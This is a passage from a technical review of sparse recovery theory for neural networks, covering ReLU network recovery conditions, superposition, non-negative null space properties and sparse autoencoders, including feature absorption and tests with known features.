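If each Pⱼ were fixed, this would be a linear model whose features are the columns of P₁A, P₂A and so on, which are copies of the data with some rows set to zero. But Pⱼ depends on hⱼ, so the columns change whenever a neuron switches on or off for an example. The network therefore has no fixed null space, and the derivation for diagonal networks does not apply.

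Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model*, avoid the moving matrix by listing every on–off pattern that any neuron could have. For m examples and d linearly independent features, the number of patterns is at most

2 Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} C(m−1, k),

where C(m−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m − 1. Three examples with two features allow six patterns, and 300 examples with ten features allow up to about 10¹⁷. The complete list is usually far too long to use in a computation, but it is fixed, which is what the theory needs.

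A neuron affects the predictions through the vector w = rh. The smallest possible ‖h‖₂² + r² for a given w is 2‖w‖₂, by the same inequality as for weight decay in diagonal networks. Finding the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights is therefore equivalent to the convex problem

minimise Σⱼ (‖wⱼ‖₂ + ‖w′ⱼ‖₂) subject to Σⱼ PⱼA(wⱼ − w′ⱼ) = y,

where wⱼ and w′ⱼ must themselves produce the pattern Pⱼ. The vectors w′ⱼ stand for neurons with negative output weights. The equivalence requires enough neurons, and it ignores their order and the splitting of one neuron into several parallel copies.

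This is basis pursuit with whole vectors in place of single coefficients. It adds up lengths instead of squared lengths, so it favours solutions in which most of the vectors are zero. A solution can therefore have few neurons, but each may use all the inputs.

### The neural isometry condition

Suppose a single neuron with input weights w* produced the outcomes, so that y = P*Aw*, where P* is its pattern. Let ŵ = w*/‖w*‖₂. The *neural isometry condition* of Wang and colleagues requires

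‖AᵀPP*A (AᵀP*A)⁻¹ ŵ‖₂ < 1

for every possible pattern P other than P*. The matrix AᵀP*A, which must be invertible, is a sum over the examples that turn on the true neuron. AᵀPP*A is the part of this sum that comes from examples shared with the other pattern. If the condition holds, every minimum-norm network that fits the data consists of the true neuron, possibly split into parallel copies, however many neurons are available.

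The neural isometry condition comes from a dual certificate. The true neuron is optimal if there is a vector λ, with one weight per example, such that AᵀP*λ = ŵ and AᵀPλ has length at most 1 for every other pattern. The condition tests only the shortest λ that satisfies the equation. It is therefore closer to the irrepresentable condition than to the null space property, and it covers one true neuron at a time.

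For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0) and the true weights are (1, 0), so the outcomes are (1, 1, 0). The first two examples turn the neuron on, and AᵀP*A is twice the identity matrix. Any other possible pattern shares at most one active example with the true pattern, so the largest value in the condition is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and recovery succeeds.

If the third input is (−½, 1) instead, a neuron with weights (1, ¾) is on for all three examples. Its pattern contains the true neuron's pattern, so the value is exactly 1 and the condition fails. The true neuron is still the unique solution, because with λ = (½, ½, 0.2) the lengths for all other patterns are below 1. The shortest candidate fails only because it gives no weight to the example on which the true neuron is off.

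This kind of failure is common. The patterns closest to the true one differ from it in a single example. If that example leaves the true neuron off, the neighbouring pattern contains the whole true pattern and the condition fails. With Gaussian inputs, each example is equally likely to turn the neuron on or leave it off, and there are at least d neighbouring patterns once m ≥ d. The condition as stated therefore holds with probability at most 2⁻ᵈ. Wang and colleagues conclude that it holds as the number of examples grows, but their calculation covers only one pattern at a fixed angle from the true neuron, not these neighbours.

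Stronger results hold for networks with a normalisation layer, which divides each neuron's outputs by their length over the training set, and for networks with a skip connection, a direct linear path from the inputs to the output. The table gives the number of random examples above which recovery succeeds with high probability.

| True rule | Network | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One given linear rule | skip connection | 2d |
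| Every linear rule at once | skip connection, data with orthonormal columns | 7.6d |
| One ReLU neuron | normalised | 2d |
| Two perpendicular ReLU neurons | normalised | about 4d in simulations |
| Three perpendicular ReLU neurons | normalised | about 6d in simulations |

The threshold for a linear rule arises because a ReLU neuron that is on for every training example behaves exactly like the skip connection on those examples. With Gaussian inputs, such a neuron almost certainly exists when m is well below 2d and almost certainly does not when m is well above it. If one exists and all the outcomes are non-negative, it can replace the skip connection without increasing the training objective, so the true rule is not the only solution. Ordinary linear regression recovers the rule from d examples, so between d and 2d examples the network can do worse despite being more flexible.

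All these thresholds grow in proportion to d, whereas the number of examples needed for sparse linear recovery grows only like log d. With 1,000 inputs, the guarantee for one normalised neuron requires more than 2,000 examples, even if the neuron uses only five inputs.

The guarantees also apply to global optima, not to the solutions that gradient descent finds. Wang and colleagues trained ReLU networks with AdamW and very weak weight decay for 400 passes over the data. The test error roughly followed the predicted pattern, but the distance to the true linear rule showed no clear threshold. They suggest that training may stop at local minima, and leave the analysis of gradient training open.

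### Recovering sparse weights

A neuron is easier to inspect if it uses few inputs. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025), in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, proved what they describe as the first recovery guarantee for ReLU networks with sparse weights. The guarantee covers two-layer networks with one output and Gaussian inputs.

The matrix B consists of the blocks P₁A, P₂A and so on, placed side by side, with each column scaled to length 1. The outcomes then satisfy y = Bw, where w contains the weights of all possible neurons and has at most s nonzero entries. Learning the network again means choosing among given features. Sparsity also reduces the number of patterns. If each neuron uses only one of 100 inputs, there are 200 patterns, and B has 20,000 columns.

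The algorithm is *iterative hard thresholding*,

w_{k+1} = H(w_k − ηBᵀ(Bw_k − y)),

where H keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each step is an ordinary gradient step followed by a cut to a fixed number of weights. The patterns stay fixed throughout, and the sparsity comes from H and not from the parametrisation or the starting weights.

The theorem assumes that every pattern is on for at least a fixed share of the examples and that any two patterns differ on at least a fixed share. With Gaussian inputs, these assumptions lead to a weaker version of the restricted isometry property, in which B may stretch sparse vectors by different amounts as long as it sends none of them to zero. The algorithm then recovers the true weights with high probability. To compensate for the weaker property, H must keep at least 32 times as many entries as the true network has nonzero weights.

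The proof needs a very large number of examples. Its lower bound on how much B can shrink sparse vectors is positive only if the number of examples exceeds (65s)⁴, or about 11 billion for five nonzero weights. In practice, the algorithm works with far less data. In experiments with 50,000 examples and 100 inputs, it generally fitted data from a sparse network better than iterative magnitude pruning, which trains a full network and repeatedly removes its smallest weights.

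The resulting networks can be small. On handwritten digits, a network with one neuron connected to one pixel told zeros from ones with 98.85% accuracy. The experiments used random patterns and updated them during training, which the theorem does not cover.

### Initialisation scale in nonlinear networks

Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2020 that nonlinear networks also move between the kernel and rich regimes as the starting scale changes. In very wide networks, the regime depends on how the output scales with width. Simon and colleagues explain that dividing the output by the square root of the width leads to the kernel regime, in which the hidden features barely change. Dividing by the width instead makes the weights move further and the features change.

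In the kernel regime, the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights. Training is then ordinary linear regression with a fixed matrix, in which each column contains the derivatives of the predictions with respect to one weight. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning of language models happens near this regime.

In the lazy regime, a network's feature matrix stays fixed and has a well-defined null space, but training doesn't favour a small ℓ1 norm. In the rich regime, training may favour a few features, but the matrix changes during training. Diagonal networks are unusual because their matrix is fixed and their training still favours few features.

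Simon and colleagues illustrate the two regimes by repeating a 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues. They trained a ReLU network with 200 neurons to match one with three neurons on two-dimensional inputs. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew considerably and clustered around the directions of the three true neurons. With a factor of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. The clusters resemble the split neurons in the theory of Wang and colleagues, where many parallel neurons count as one. Anyone counting the network's features would first need to merge the neurons in each cluster.

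*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) tests whether networks learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. The networks received the sines and cosines of two angles and had to report whether exactly one of the sines was positive. Networks that started from small weights nearly ignored the cosines and gave correct answers in a region of angles not seen in training. Networks that started from large weights mixed all four inputs at random and failed in that region.

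This looks like feature selection because the relevant directions happen to coincide with two of the inputs. When Brandon and colleagues shifted the angles at which the answer changes, the relevant quantities became combinations of sines and cosines. A network that keeps only those combinations still uses all four inputs. Its solution has low rank but is not sparse, so the experiment does not show a preference for few inputs.

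A direction also needs to mean the same thing in different contexts. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies this for two concepts, such as shape and colour. It compares the direction from circles to squares among red objects with the corresponding direction among blue objects. If the cosine between the two is 1, a shape detector built using only red objects points in the right direction for blue ones too.

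For a two-layer linear network whose output layer always stays at its optimum, they derive the final cosine as

(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Here ν_x measures how strongly the inputs depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the targets. For ν_x = 0.5 and ν_y = 0.1, the cosine is about 0.63. If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, ν_y is zero and the final cosine is 1.

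The starting weights do not appear in the formula. In this model, initialisation scale controls the highest cosine reached during training but not the final one. Greater depth improves the alignment. Yang and colleagues also prove that ReLU weakens the alignment between a neuron's input and its output, and find evidence of this in the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3.

These three studies measure how weights move, the geometry of activations and the angles between concept directions. None of them measures a null space constant, which is defined only for a fixed matrix and a particular ℓ1 minimiser. After training, one could freeze the hidden layer, use each neuron's activations on the training examples as a column of A, and compute ϱ for the output weights. The result would show whether ℓ1 minimisation selects a unique set of the trained neurons, but not why training produced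 those neurons or whether another run would produce the same ones.

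## Recovering active features from a network's activations

A layer of a neural network can store more features than it has neurons. If only a few of them are active on an input, an algorithm can often identify them from the activations alone. Minimising the ℓ1 norm does this with far fewer neurons than reading each feature with a fixed weighted sum of the activations. But the proofs assume random or specially constructed feature directions. In the few trained dictionaries that researchers have measured, the directions overlap somewhat more than random ones.

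As in the introduction, the activation vector for one input is a weighted sum of feature directions. We write it as y = Wx and assume that the dictionary W is known and its columns w₁, …, w_n have length 1. In this section, d is the number of neurons (it was the number of features in the regression sections), n is the number of features, and k is the number of features active on one input.

### Superposition and its toy model

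Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data with sparse features to find out when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which they call *superposition*. The toy model compresses x to Wx and then estimates x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Before the ReLU, the entry for feature i is

xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ + bᵢ.

The middle term is *interference*, the contribution of other active features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. When there are more than d directions in d dimensions, some must overlap. The ReLU removes negative interference on inactive features. A negative bias bᵢ removes small positive interference but also shrinks the estimates of active features.

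The smallest case has two features on one neuron, with directions 1 and −1, so the activation is x₁ − x₂. The ReLU readout is exact unless both features are active at once. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each feature is independently active with probability 0.01, this readout explains 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains only half, however rare the features are.

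A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. For example, if two feature directions each align with one neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular.

### Three features in a plane

Now take two neurons and three features, with directions at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

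They sum to zero, so the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), as in the small example from the introduction. The null space property therefore holds at order 1 but not at order 2.

Suppose features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1. The activation vector is w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, and every solution has the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t). Ordinary basis pursuit returns (0, 0, −1), the solution at t = −1, because its ℓ1 norm is 1 and the norm of the true solution, (1, 1, 0), is 2. The returned solution contains only feature 3, with a negative strength, instead of features 1 and 2.

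Many features, such as how much a text mentions a dog, cannot have a negative strength. If we allow only non-negative solutions, t must be at least 0. The sum of the entries is then 2 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, so the minimiser is the correct answer, (1, 1, 0). The same argument works for any two active features at any positive strengths.

Recovery fails when all three features are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue. Dark red, with strengths (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon colour, with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), produce the same activation vector, so no decoder can tell them apart. Non-negative ℓ1 minimisation returns dark red in both cases.

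The toy model's readout also correctly identifies two active features when every feature is either on or off. For x = (1, 1, 0), the product WᵀWx is (1/2, 1/2, −1), and the ReLU leaves (1/2, 1/2, 0). But the readout can miss a weak feature. For x = (1, 0.4, 0), the product is (0.8, −0.1, −0.7), so feature 2 appears inactive. Any bias large enough to make it appear active here would also make it appear active when no feature is. Non-negative ℓ1 minimisation recovers both strengths exactly.

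### The condition for non-negative features

To find the general condition, let x be a non-negative vector with support S, and let x + v be another non-negative solution. Outside S the entries of x are zero, so those of v cannot be negative. Since all entries of both solutions are non-negative, their ℓ1 norms differ by exactly v₁ + … + v_n. The vector x is therefore the unique minimiser if

v₁ + … + v_n > 0

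for every nonzero v in the null space with no negative entry outside S. Non-negative ℓ1 minimisation recovers every non-negative s-sparse vector if and only if this holds for all S with at most s positions. *Sparse Recovery of Positive Signals with Minimal Expansion* (2009) calls this the *non-negative null space property*.

The ordinary property implies this one, because the ordinary property must hold for null-space vectors of every sign pattern. In the plane, the only vectors to test for two active features are the positive multiples of (1, 1, 1). Their sums are positive, so the condition holds. For three active features, S contains every position, so (−1, −1, −1) must also be tested, and the condition fails because its sum is negative.

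The weaker condition also has a dual certificate. According to *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013), this is a weighted sum of the neurons that equals 1 for each active feature's direction and is below 1 for every other direction. For features 1 and 2, the weights (1, √3) give the values 1, 1 and −2. Ordinary basis pursuit fails here because it also requires the last value to be above −1.

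For some dictionaries, the sparse vector is the only non-negative solution, so there is no need to minimise anything. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) shows that this holds for every non-negative k-sparse vector exactly when every nonzero null-space vector has at least k + 1 positive and k + 1 negative entries. The three features in the plane fail this condition because their null space contains (1, 1, 1), which has no negative entries. Adding the same positive amount to all three features therefore always gives another non-negative solution.

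*Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements* (2016) proves that, under related conditions, a non-negative least-squares fit recovers the features with error proportional to the noise, without an estimate of the noise level. The conditions require a weighted sum of the neurons that is positive for every feature direction. No such sum exists when directions cancel each other, as opposite pairs and the three in the plane do.

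### How many neurons each decoder needs

For basis pursuit, the number of neurons takes the place of the number of examples in regression. With suitable directions, basis pursuit can recover every k-sparse x exactly from on the order of k log(n/k) neurons.

A linear readout estimates each feature as a fixed weighted sum of the neurons, so it cannot remove interference. Random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, and the largest overlaps are about √(log n/d). In the worst case, k active features with these largest overlaps all push the estimate the same way, and keeping the error small takes on the order of k² log n neurons. For a typical input, the contributions have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the total grows like √k instead of k, and k log n neurons are enough.

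The readout directions can differ from the feature directions. Two features with overlapping directions can still have perfect linear readouts if each readout is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Even so, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that, for any choice of feature and readout directions, accurate estimates for all k-sparse inputs require at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k) neurons. Adding a bias and an activation function does not reduce this number much.

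| Decoder | What it recovers | Order of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | every k-sparse x, exactly | k log(n/k) |
| Linear readout, all inputs | each strength to within ε | between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n |
| Linear readout, typical input | each strength to within ε | k log n |
| ReLU readout, all inputs | which on/off features are active | k² for the best directions, k² log n for Gaussian ones |
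| ReLU readout, typical input | which on/off features are active | k log n |

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, estimate that when 100 of a million features are active, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 neurons and linear recovery needs about 20,000. They note that a typical transformer layer has 4,096. The unknown constants in the formulas are set to 1 in both estimates, so the results are orders of magnitude rather than thresholds.

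More precise estimates exist for basis pursuit with Gaussian directions. *How little data is enough?* describes two theories of when ℓ1 minimisation starts to succeed, one of which distinguishes recovering all sparse vectors from recovering most of them. The formula of Amelunxen, Lotz, McCoy and Tropp gives about 1,300 neurons for recovering most vectors with 100 active features among a million, or about 1,200 if the strengths are non-negative. Non-negativity saves relatively few neurons in a random dictionary of this size, although in the plane it determines whether recovery succeeds.

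In September 2026, Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proved the result for linear readouts on typical inputs. The feature directions are independent and uniformly random, and the set of active features is fixed before the directions are drawn. Without noise, every estimate is within ε of the true strength with probability at least 1 − δ if

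d ≥ (2k/ε²) log(2n/δ).

The number of neurons needed is of the same order as for basis pursuit, up to the logarithm, but the constants are much larger. For 100 active features among a million and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 15,300 neurons at ε = 0.5, an error just small enough to tell whether an on/off feature is active, and about 382,000 at ε = 0.1. Basis pursuit has no such trade-off because it recovers the strengths exactly. Vompa calls the link to language models speculative because their feature directions may not be uniformly random.

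### A test that is easy to compute

The toy model's ReLU readout has an exact criterion for on/off features. When feature i is off, up to k active features can push its entry up, so the bias must cancel the sum of the k largest positive overlaps with wᵢ. When it is on, up to k − 1 others can push its entry down. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a suitable bias exists if and only if, for every i,

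(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, in absolute value) < ‖wᵢ‖₂².

Anyone who has W can check this by computing and sorting all pairwise inner products, whereas the null space property is hard to verify.

The criterion is easiest to apply to an *equiangular tight frame*, a set of unit vectors whose pairwise overlaps are all equally large and as small as possible. With 50 features in 25 neurons, every overlap is 1/7 in size. Three active features give a total of 5/7, which meets the criterion, and four give 7/7, which does not. This limit is set by the worst combination of features, but in one of the paper's illustrations, the readout correctly identifies six active features in a frame of this size.

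For equiangular tight frames with many more features than neurons, the worst-case limit is about √d/2 active features. For Gaussian directions, it is at least on the order of √(d/log n). If the active features are chosen at random, the limit rises to the order of d/log n, assuming that the directions are evenly spread and the largest overlap μ is well below 1/log n.

The theorem's constants make its guarantee weak at realistic sizes. For 4,096 neurons, 100,000 features and a 1% chance of error, it guarantees recovery for an average of about 20 active features if all overlaps are as small as possible. An equiangular frame of that size, if one exists, would allow recovery of any 33 active features, so the constants in the proof must be loose. For random directions, the largest overlap, μ, would be about 0.1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

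### New combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested decoders on feature combinations that did not occur in the training data. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data pair feature 1 with feature 3. A linear classifier trained to detect feature 1 can partly rely on feature 2, which then causes errors on the test data.

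Minimising the error plus an ℓ1 penalty separately for each input avoids this problem, because the calculation uses only W and the activation vector. With the true dictionary, this method was about 97% accurate at detecting whether a given feature was above half strength in new combinations, for dictionaries of 50 to 10,000 features. But it gave little improvement with a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, because the columns often pointed in the wrong directions.

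### What training can still influence

Here, whoever inspects the trained network computes x for each input with a solver or a single readout, whereas in the regression sections gradient descent acts on x. The initialisation scale α and the depth D can therefore affect the recovered x only through the W that training produced.

One could solve Wx = y by running gradient flow on x = u^D − v^D, and the earlier results on α and D would then apply. But α and D would be settings of the solver, unrelated to how the network was trained.

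The theory of diagonal networks assumes a fixed matrix, so it does not predict W. The evidence on how training arranges feature directions comes mostly from small experiments. According to Shi and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues found opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra in their toy models, and the arrangement depended on how sparse and how important the features were. Other toy models with correlated features produced clusters of similar directions. Random starting weights can also put several features on the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and some kinds of regularisation preserve this arrangement.

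Training can produce a W that allows recovery if recovery is the objective. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, trained a compression matrix and a readout together to reconstruct sparse features. Different random seeds led to different matrices, but the readout trained with each matrix recovered the features almost perfectly as long as the number of neurons stayed above roughly k log(n/k). This result need not hold for language models, because they are trained to make good predictions rather than to keep every feature recoverable.

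### Measurements on trained dictionaries

The guarantees above hold for random or specially built matrices, so one has to check whether they also hold for a trained W. Since nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, researchers measure the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn from its activations.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Checking restricted isometry for all supports is impractical, so they looked only at sets of features that the autoencoder rated highest on real inputs. Each set contained 80 features, twice the number active on one input. They summed each feature's squared overlaps with the other 79 in its set, then averaged these sums.

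| Dictionary (768 dimensions, 4,096 features) | Statistic | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data from random directions | about 0.10 | 0.036 |
| Vision model DINOv2 | 0.163 | 0.045 |
| Language model Pythia-160M | 0.183 | 0.048 |

The last column gives the overlap that would produce the statistic if all pairs overlapped equally. For random directions, the expected value of the statistic is 79/768 ≈ 0.103, which agrees with the measurement. The overlaps in the language model's dictionary are about a third larger than those between random directions.

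A statistic of 0.183 implies a restricted isometry constant of at least √0.183 ≈ 0.43. The recovery theorem allows values up to 0.71, but the statistic averages over all directions within each set, while the constant depends on the worst one, so the result neither confirms nor rules out the guarantee. Still, there is some room for imperfect directions, because the layer has 768 neurons and basis pursuit in a random dictionary of this size would recover most vectors with 40 active features from about 250. When Nelson and colleagues penalized the statistic during training and allowed negative strengths, it fell to 0.114 for the language model and 0.130 for the vision model.

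They also cite evidence that learned dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. An exactly opposite pair breaks the ordinary null space property even at order 1, just as two identical columns do. The non-negative property can still hold at that order, as in the example with two features on one neuron. If all strengths are non-negative, a test that ignores the signs of overlaps would wrongly reject such a dictionary.

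Other papers measure overlaps between pairs of features. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the overlaps in dictionaries of standard sparse autoencoders for vision models cluster sharply around zero, while autoencoders that select features one after another produce a broader distribution. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that when a model stores many more features than it has dimensions, squared overlaps shrink in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, as they do for random directions. Four families of open language models matched the predictions of the paper's toy model. But small pairwise overlaps do not ensure recovery. For example, the three directions in the plane are as far apart as possible, yet the pattern with all three active cannot be detected.

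In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume a form of restricted isometry, in which ‖Wv‖₂ ≥ γ‖v‖₂ for some γ > 0 and every 2k-sparse v. Two different k-sparse vectors then never produce the same activations, although basis pursuit may still choose a denser solution with a smaller ℓ1 norm. With further assumptions about the data, they predict that larger learned dictionaries keep the most common features of smaller ones. In two large text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. This result supports the theory as a whole but does not measure γ for either model.

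## Training a sparse autoencoder to find the features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns both a dictionary and the strengths of its features from a network's activations alone. As the introduction explained, a wrong dictionary can also have the null space property, so the property cannot determine which dictionary an SAE learns. If one feature occurs only together with another, the training objective can even be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the right one. SAEs find many directions that people can interpret and use to change a model's behaviour, but the directions vary with the random start, the sparsity setting and the amount of training data.

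### Encoder, decoder and objective

An SAE has two layers. From an activation vector y, the encoder computes the strengths x, and the decoder uses them to reconstruct the activation:

x = ReLU(Vy + c) and ŷ = Wx + b.

The columns w₁, …, w_n of W form the learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, train V, W and the offsets b and c by minimising the average over many activation vectors of

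‖y − ŷ‖₂² + λ Σᵢ xᵢ‖wᵢ‖₂.

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an ℓ1 penalty on the strengths. Without the factor ‖wᵢ‖₂, training could lower the penalty by halving the strengths and doubling the columns, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Many SAEs fix the length of every column at 1 instead. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the two versions have the same solutions up to scaling if the strengths can take any non-negative values.

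Other SAEs have no ℓ1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch, so the number of active features can vary between inputs.

If W were known, one could use a solver to find the strengths for each input, as in the previous section. The encoder replaces the solver with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Nelson and colleagues suggest that such an encoder is too simple to find the solutions that sparse coding theory covers, so an SAE with the right dictionary may still compute the wrong strengths.

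The penalty or the TopK rule ensures that an SAE becomes sparse, so it does not need small starting weights for this. The starting weights can still affect which solution training reaches, because the objective is not jointly convex in the dictionary and the strengths.

### A wrong dictionary with a lower penalty

Let a and b be perpendicular feature directions of length 1, and suppose b is active only when a is, as a "labrador" feature would be active only when a "dog" feature is. If feature strengths are always 0 or 1, every nonzero activation is either a or a + b. We compare the true dictionary, with columns a and b, to a wrong one with columns a and c = (a + b)/√2.

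| Activation | Code with columns a, b | ℓ1 norm | Code with columns a, c | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| a + b | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, √2) | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. Both have linearly independent columns, so the null space property holds trivially. Given either dictionary, basis pursuit finds the codes in the table. But the average ℓ1 penalty is lower with the wrong dictionary. If a is active on 25% of inputs and b on 5%, the average is 0.30 for the true dictionary and 0.27 for the wrong one.

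No other dictionary with columns of length 1 can encode these activations exactly with a lower ℓ1 norm. By the triangle inequality, the ℓ1 norm of an exact code for y is at least ‖y‖₂, with equality when a single column points in the direction of y. The wrong dictionary has a column in the direction of each activation, a and a + b, so it reaches the minimum for both, which is 1 for a and √2 for a + b.

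A wider dictionary that contains a, b and c doesn't help either. It is, up to a common factor, the matrix from the three-column example in the section on ℓ1 minimisation, where the minimiser for a + b uses only c.

The wrong dictionary loses its advantage if b also occurs alone often enough. Since b = √2c − a, an exact code for b would need a negative strength on a, which the ReLU rules out. The best non-negative code with columns a and c leaves half of b's squared length unexplained.

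### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues observed this effect in trained SAEs and called it *feature absorption*. They first generated data from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four columns on it. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, one column became the sum of the two, and the column for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present.

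Chanin and colleagues then studied SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. One SAE had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, but on the word "short" a separate feature for that word activated instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. After they removed the component along the "starts with S" direction, deleting the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on how the model spelled the word.

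Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more of it, so training a larger SAE is unlikely to solve the problem.

Dorrell derives a more general condition on the features of an optimal dictionary. Each feature's values are shifted to have a mean of zero and scaled to have a minimum of −1. For two features, the negative cosine between their directions must lie within the range of these values that one takes while the other is off. When "dog" is off, "labrador" is always off too, so this range contains only −1. The cosine must then be 1, so the directions coincide. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a parent and its child as separate features, whether or not the network represents them separately.

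Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations on the kind of text used for training. He did find violations when he applied the same SAE to French or German Wikipedia or to code. This suggests that the objective strongly shapes the learned features, and that these features may fit other data less well.

The triangle inequality also helps explain *feature splitting*, in which a broad feature of a small SAE becomes several narrow ones in a larger SAE. For example, a feature for base64, which encodes data as characters, splits into separate features for digits and letters. With enough columns, the objective is lowest when each activation has its own column, so no width yields a final list of features.

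A strong penalty can cause the opposite problem by removing detail. Suppose k children of one parent are active, each with its own component of size α. According to *HiPACE* (2026), coding the children separately and using only the parent's direction give the same training loss at λ = α²k/(k − 1). Above this value, the code with the lower loss no longer distinguishes children such as apples and pears.

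### What theory guarantees

*Position* (2025) summarises two conditions under which dictionary learning can identify the true features, up to their order and scale. The strengths must be diverse enough to cover the possible combinations of features, and the dictionary must satisfy a structural condition, such as one on its *spark*, the smallest number of linearly dependent columns. If the spark exceeds 2k, two different k-sparse vectors never produce the same activation. The null space property of order k implies this, but it doesn't guarantee that the strengths are diverse. In the example with a and b, the dictionary meets the structural condition, but the strengths are not diverse because b never occurs without a.

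*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true feature directions minimise an SAE's loss in the limit where at most one feature is active at a time. The proof assumes that no two feature directions have a positive overlap and that the SAE has at least as many columns as there are features. If the numbers of columns and features are equal, the true directions are the only minimiser. The assumption about overlaps is restrictive because at most 2d directions in a d-dimensional space can satisfy it, so a layer with 768 neurons could hold no more than 1,536 features.

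*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, October 2026) connects the training of a classifier to the null space. It assumes that k-sparse hidden variables z generate the inputs, and that the labels depend on z only through A*z, where A* has fewer rows than columns. If the network has at least as many neurons as A* has independent rows and training reaches a global minimum, the part of the representation that the output layer uses equals Az, where A has the same null space as A*.

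If A* has the null space property of order k, then so does A, and someone who knew A could recover z by basis pursuit (ℓ1 minimisation). Zhou and Klindt assume only that the spark of A* exceeds 2k. This makes z the unique k-sparse solution but does not guarantee that basis pursuit finds it.

The theorem leaves open how to find A. In simulations, Zhou and Klindt recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly with supervision. Without supervision, dictionary learning reached a mean correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one was active at a time, and noticeably less when more were active. The theorem also doesn't cover networks with fewer neurons than the labels require. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder for such networks is generally nonlinear, but their proof assumes that the hidden variables fill an open region, which sparse ones do not.

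### Tests with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of columns and level of sparsity.

When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned column. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, mostly the more common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

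This test is demanding because non-negative ℓ1 minimisation would often fail with 100 neurons, even if given the true dictionary. The formula of Amelunxen and colleagues from the previous section implies that it would need about 117 to find 20 active features among 3,200. TopK's success in the easier setting shows that an SAE can learn the right directions even where ℓ1 minimisation, given those directions, could not reliably recover the features' strengths.

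### Decoders that stay close to random

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones. One version kept the decoder columns fixed at their random initial values, and another kept the encoder's weight vectors fixed at theirs. A third, called *soft-frozen*, let each decoder column move only while its cosine with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

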